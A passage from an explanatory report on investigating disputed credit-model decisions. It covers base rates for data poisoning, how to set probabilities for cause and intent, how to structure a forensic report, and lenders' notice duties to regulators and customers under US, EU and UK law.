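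These figures support the view that computer problems in finance are more often accidental than malicious, but they provide little evidence about models. Most incidents qualified as major because a service was down for too long or because too many clients or transactions were affected. A loan model that approves the wrong people without anyone noticing would probably not qualify. The European Supervisory Authorities also count an event once for every firm that reports it, so one payment-system outage or power cut can add many incidents to the total. The authorities left out about 15% of notified incidents because no final report had arrived by February 2026.

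Commercial surveys give much higher figures for attacks. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of organisations experienced AI data poisoning within a year. IO, a seller of compliance software, published the survey, which polled 3,001 information security workers in Britain and the United States. Some respondents may well have counted attempted or suspected poisoning, and few firms can confirm that poisoning occurred. In the same survey, 71% said their organisation had been fined over a data breach or a violation of data protection rules in the past year. Such a high rate is very hard to believe, which casts doubt on the other answers.

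The 26% figure has also been repeated without its context. Mindgard's *Data Poisoning in Machine Learning*, a web page from a company that sells AI security testing, attributes it to "one study" and says it is significantly higher than in past years. However, the chart in Muncaster that compares 2024 with 2025 does not include data poisoning among its seven kinds of incident.

Even an accurate survey of this kind could not supply the starting probability. It would measure the share of firms that suffered at least one attack, but the investigator needs the share of disputed decisions that resulted from one. Suppose 26% of lenders really are poisoned each year, each lender has 1,000 disputed decisions, and a poisoning causes five of them. The starting probability for one dispute is then 0.13%. The likelihoods in the first table raise that to 22%, whereas they would raise a starting probability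 of 26% to 99%.

Reports from security firms have a similar gap. As evidence that the threat is real, Ahad and colleagues cite a Microsoft finding that 31 companies were poisoning the memory of AI assistants. Later, they describe the 31 as organisations caught in a cycle of retraining after such attacks. Under either description, the figure can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many assistants Microsoft examined.

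A lender's own resolved disputes are probably the best source, although a small lender may have only a few dozen. The investigator should then choose a plausible range, such as 1% to 20%, and report the conclusion at both ends so the reader can see whether it depends on the figure chosen.

### Writing the report

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say a forensic report must have methods and custody records that withstand challenge, be clear to non-specialists, convey uncertainty faithfully and meet any legal deadlines. They add that the field has no agreed vocabulary for uncertainty when access is limited. A lender can instead give a probability for each claim, along with the starting probabilities and likelihoods used to calculate it.

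For the case above, with data error as a separate cause, the report might contain the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | False records from one supplier caused the approval (about 97%) |
| Intent | Deliberate corruption is more likely than error (69% against 28%), but this depends mainly on the starting figures |
| Tested | Replay, retraining and traceback, with file hashes, dates and the tolerances set beforehand |
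| Excluded | A wrong cut-off, because the logged score and action match the approved rule |
| Still possible | An honest export error by the supplier; a wrong setting (about 2%) |
| Not tested | The supplier's own systems, because it refused access |
| Other decisions | All decisions by this model version, and other models trained on the supplier's records |

The report should state the cause and the intent as separate findings. The lender can remove the supplier's records at once based on the 97% for cause, but accusing the supplier of fraud would be unwise with only 69% for intent.

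"Excluded" should mean that the test would very probably have found the cause if it had been present. In the earlier sampling example, a check of 50 loans from the whole file would probably have missed all 70 false labels, so a clean result would exclude almost nothing. The report should give the chance of a miss for each negative result. It should also list untested causes separately from those that a test failed to find.

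The lender can find the other suspect decisions by running every application that this version scored through the corrected model and listing the ones where the decision changes. If the poisoned version had scored 3,000 applications, including 300 with high debt, it would have wrongly approved all 300, and the other 2,700 decisions would stand. This check uses the logged inputs, so it will miss any application whose logged debt figure is false.

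Firms must sometimes report an incident before they can finish investigating it. For a major computer incident, EU rules require a first notice within a day and a final report only after the firm has found the root cause. The first notice should describe the harm and leave the cause open. A firm that blames the model too early may retrain it, as in the study by Ahad and colleagues, and leave the real cause unfixed.

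### What the customer must be told

The law mostly protects customers harmed by a decision, so a lender often owes nothing to one who benefited from a mistake. In the United States, Regulation B has long required lenders to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The high-debt applicant in the invented case got her loan, so the lender owes her no such notice. If the lender later used her corrected score to cut her credit limit, it would generally have to give her its reasons.

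The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used. If a false debt figure led to a refusal, "debt too high" correctly describes how the model reached its score, even though the figure was wrong. The rule does not clearly require the lender to add that its model or data were faulty. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps more with false inputs. When a refusal relies on a credit report, the lender must name the bureau, and the customer can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

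In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant, fully automated decisions. They can usually also ask for a human review and contest the result. In a 2025 case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain how it had actually used the person's data, and that providing a formula was not enough. The court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. For example, the invented lender could tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her with a debt of 1.2 instead of 2.0. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions but keeps the customer's rights to information, human review and challenge.

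The EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions. Like the Act's logging duties, this right will probably have little effect on lenders before December 2027.

If records were poisoned, the lender may also have to report a personal data breach. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, this includes a security breach that leads to the unauthorised alteration of personal data. An attacker who relabels 70 real borrowers' loans may well have caused one, even though the false labels make the borrowers look better. The lender would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. It would have to tell the borrowers only if the risk to them was high.
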